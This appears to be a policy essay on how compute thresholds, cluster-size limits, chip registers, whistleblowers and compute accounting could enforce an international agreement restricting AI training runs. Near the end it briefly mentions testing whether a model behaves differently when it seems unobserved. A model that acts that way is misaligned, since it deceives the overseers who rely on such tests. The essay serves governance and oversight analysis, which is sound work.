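At 40% utilization, a cluster of about 8,800 H100s needs 10.9 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. The US chip threshold was more than eleven times as high. The Commerce Department estimated that no more than 15 companies, all of them large, exceeded its thresholds in 2024. The drawback of a threshold at 8,800 chips is that it would presumably have covered many more companies.

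Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

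The 10^24 FLOP threshold is below the training compute of some existing models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3×10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take five years. The shorter time is the safer basis for a rule, since a developer can choose the faster format.

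Two years is 2.2 times the longest useful run of 10.9 months. A limit of 35 H100s would only just pass the same test, so the proposed limit is stricter than the test requires by a factor of just over two.

A developer that doesn't mind being overtaken can still train for two years or more, so the test is better at keeping permitted clusters away from the frontier than at stopping every model above the threshold.

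### How better algorithms use up the margin

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then a year from now 16 H100s could match today's 10^24-FLOP models in eight months, which is shorter than the longest useful run. The margin would be gone after about nine months of this progress.

Keeping the original margin would require cutting the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to one after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that regulators would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, and consider this undesirable even if it were possible. Their draft therefore bans much of the research that makes training more efficient.

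Progress may be slower than this for small runs. At the lower estimates of 1.3x to 1.6x a year, the limit would fall to one H100 in six to eleven years.

Progress can also come in jumps, which would give regulators less time to adjust than a steady rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar invention would reduce the two years on 16 H100s to just over three months, possibly before anyone had updated the limit.

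### Slower progress makes longer runs worthwhile

Restricting research protects the limit on cluster size, but it also lengthens the longest useful training run, because developers gain little by starting later if methods hardly improve. Rahman estimates that the longest useful run would be about two years under restrictions like those Scher and colleagues propose.

Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s also need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the margin disappears this way too. Their draft allows for a lower limit and mentions eight H100s, which would need four years.

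Even so, slower progress leaves a small cluster much worse off. The table shows the best that 16 H100s could achieve within three years and within five, again in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization. Each result is the compute needed to train an equally capable model with today's methods.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Longest useful run | Best result within three years (FLOP) | Best result within five years (FLOP) |
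|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 10.9 months | 4.5×10^24 | 4.1×10^25 |
| 1.5x | 2.5 years | 1.5×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 |
| None | No limit | 1.5×10^24 | 2.5×10^24 |

If research progress is 3x a year, a cluster that small could match Llama 3.1 405B within five years, but with no progress it would fall short of DeepSeek-V3 even after training for all five. Slowing research progress from 3x to 1.5x a year makes the longest useful run almost three times as long but cuts what the cluster can achieve in five years by more than 90%.

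If progress stopped completely, a run would be useful however long it took, and the cluster limit could only slow a violator down. The agreement would then depend on someone discovering the run before it finished.

### Smaller sites are harder to see

Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 145 megawatts. They believe intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

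How well a government can enforce a compute threshold by finding large sites depends on the threshold. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s need almost ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is close to the longest useful run, so a government that could find every site of that size would have a reasonable check on a 10^26 threshold. The same chips reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, so a government can't enforce a threshold that low by looking for large buildings.

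In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can follow new ones from the factory to the site where they are installed. Chips sold before an agreement are harder to account for. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to find and register them, using sales records, mandatory reports and interviews with people who build data centers.

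### Longer runs leave more time to find them

A small site has to run for longer to do the same work, and each extra month is another chance for someone to discover it. If the monthly chance of discovery is proportional to the number of chips, the overall risk is about the same regardless of the site's size, as is the number of hardware failures.

Detection methods differ in how closely they follow this rule. Satellite images and power records probably become less useful faster than the site shrinks, since a three-megawatt site stands out much less than a site fifty times as large. A government that relied on them alone would find a slow run harder to detect.

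Whistleblowers, by contrast, are more likely to expose a project that uses fewer chips for longer. Training a model on an eighth of the chips takes more than an eighth of the staff, and those people have to keep the secret for nearly seven times as long. If there were a 2% chance each month that someone reported an illegal project, the chance of a report would be about 5% over a ten-week run and about 28% over sixteen months. The 2% is invented, but any steady monthly chance would make a report more likely over the longer run. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and note strong precedent for them.

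Chip registers are also more useful when runs are long. Under the draft agreement, countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A ten-week run could start and finish between two updates, while a two-year run would span eight.

More checks help only if each one has a real chance of finding something new. Chips left out of a register the first time may be left out of every update, and photographing the same building every month adds little if nobody suspects it. Unannounced inspections, new informants and changes in what inspectors look for are more likely to uncover something during the extra months.

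If a government has good chip records and protects whistleblowers, the extra time in which a longer run could be detected seems likely to outweigh the difficulty of finding a smaller site. If it has neither, the smaller site is the bigger problem. This is a judgment based on how the detection methods work, since no one has measured detection rates for secret training runs.

### Accounting for chip-hours

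Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check known sites called "compute accounting". A data center records what its chips do, inspectors verify the records, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned run. Run length hardly affects this method, because a run needs roughly the same number of chip-hours at any speed.

Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A site with 2,048 H100s has 17.9 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors must account for at least 98.4% of them to rule out a banned run within the year. At a site with 16,384 chips, they must account for 99.8%. A banned run is easier to rule out at the smaller site, but the accounting has to cover the longest run the rule-maker is worried about. If that is two years, the same 280,000 hours could be spread over twice as long, and inspectors would have to account for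 99.2% of the chip-hours at the 2,048-chip site.

The method is far from ready. Inspectors may need to repeat some of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard for rival governments to arrange. They also warn that many ways of telling training apart from ordinary use might fail against a determined state.

### Watching a model as it trains

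When a developer does cooperate with regulators, slow training also gives researchers more time to study the model before it is finished. After Llama's run crosses the European compute threshold, 53 days of training remain on 16,384 chips and 360 days on 2,048. During that time, researchers can examine what is happening inside the model or test whether it behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved.

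Suppose thorough testing of one checkpoint takes two weeks. In that time, the model completes about 3% of its training on the smaller cluster but almost a fifth on the larger one, where it will have changed a good deal by the time the results arrive. A sixteen-month run also leaves time to use tests invented after it began.

Scher and colleagues include this kind of oversight in their draft agreement. For approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would review the code and data beforehand and could then request checkpoints. If a model showed worrying abilities, the agreement's technical body could order a pause. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they say that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

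If regulators can order a pause, the case for slow training is weaker, because they can stop a fast run for two weeks and test a model that isn't changing. But they may hesitate when a pause is expensive. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour per H100, two idle weeks cost about $15 million for a fast run on 16,384 H100s and $1.9 million for a slow run on 2,048. The developer of the slow run can also keep training during the tests and lose little if the results lead it to return to the tested checkpoint.
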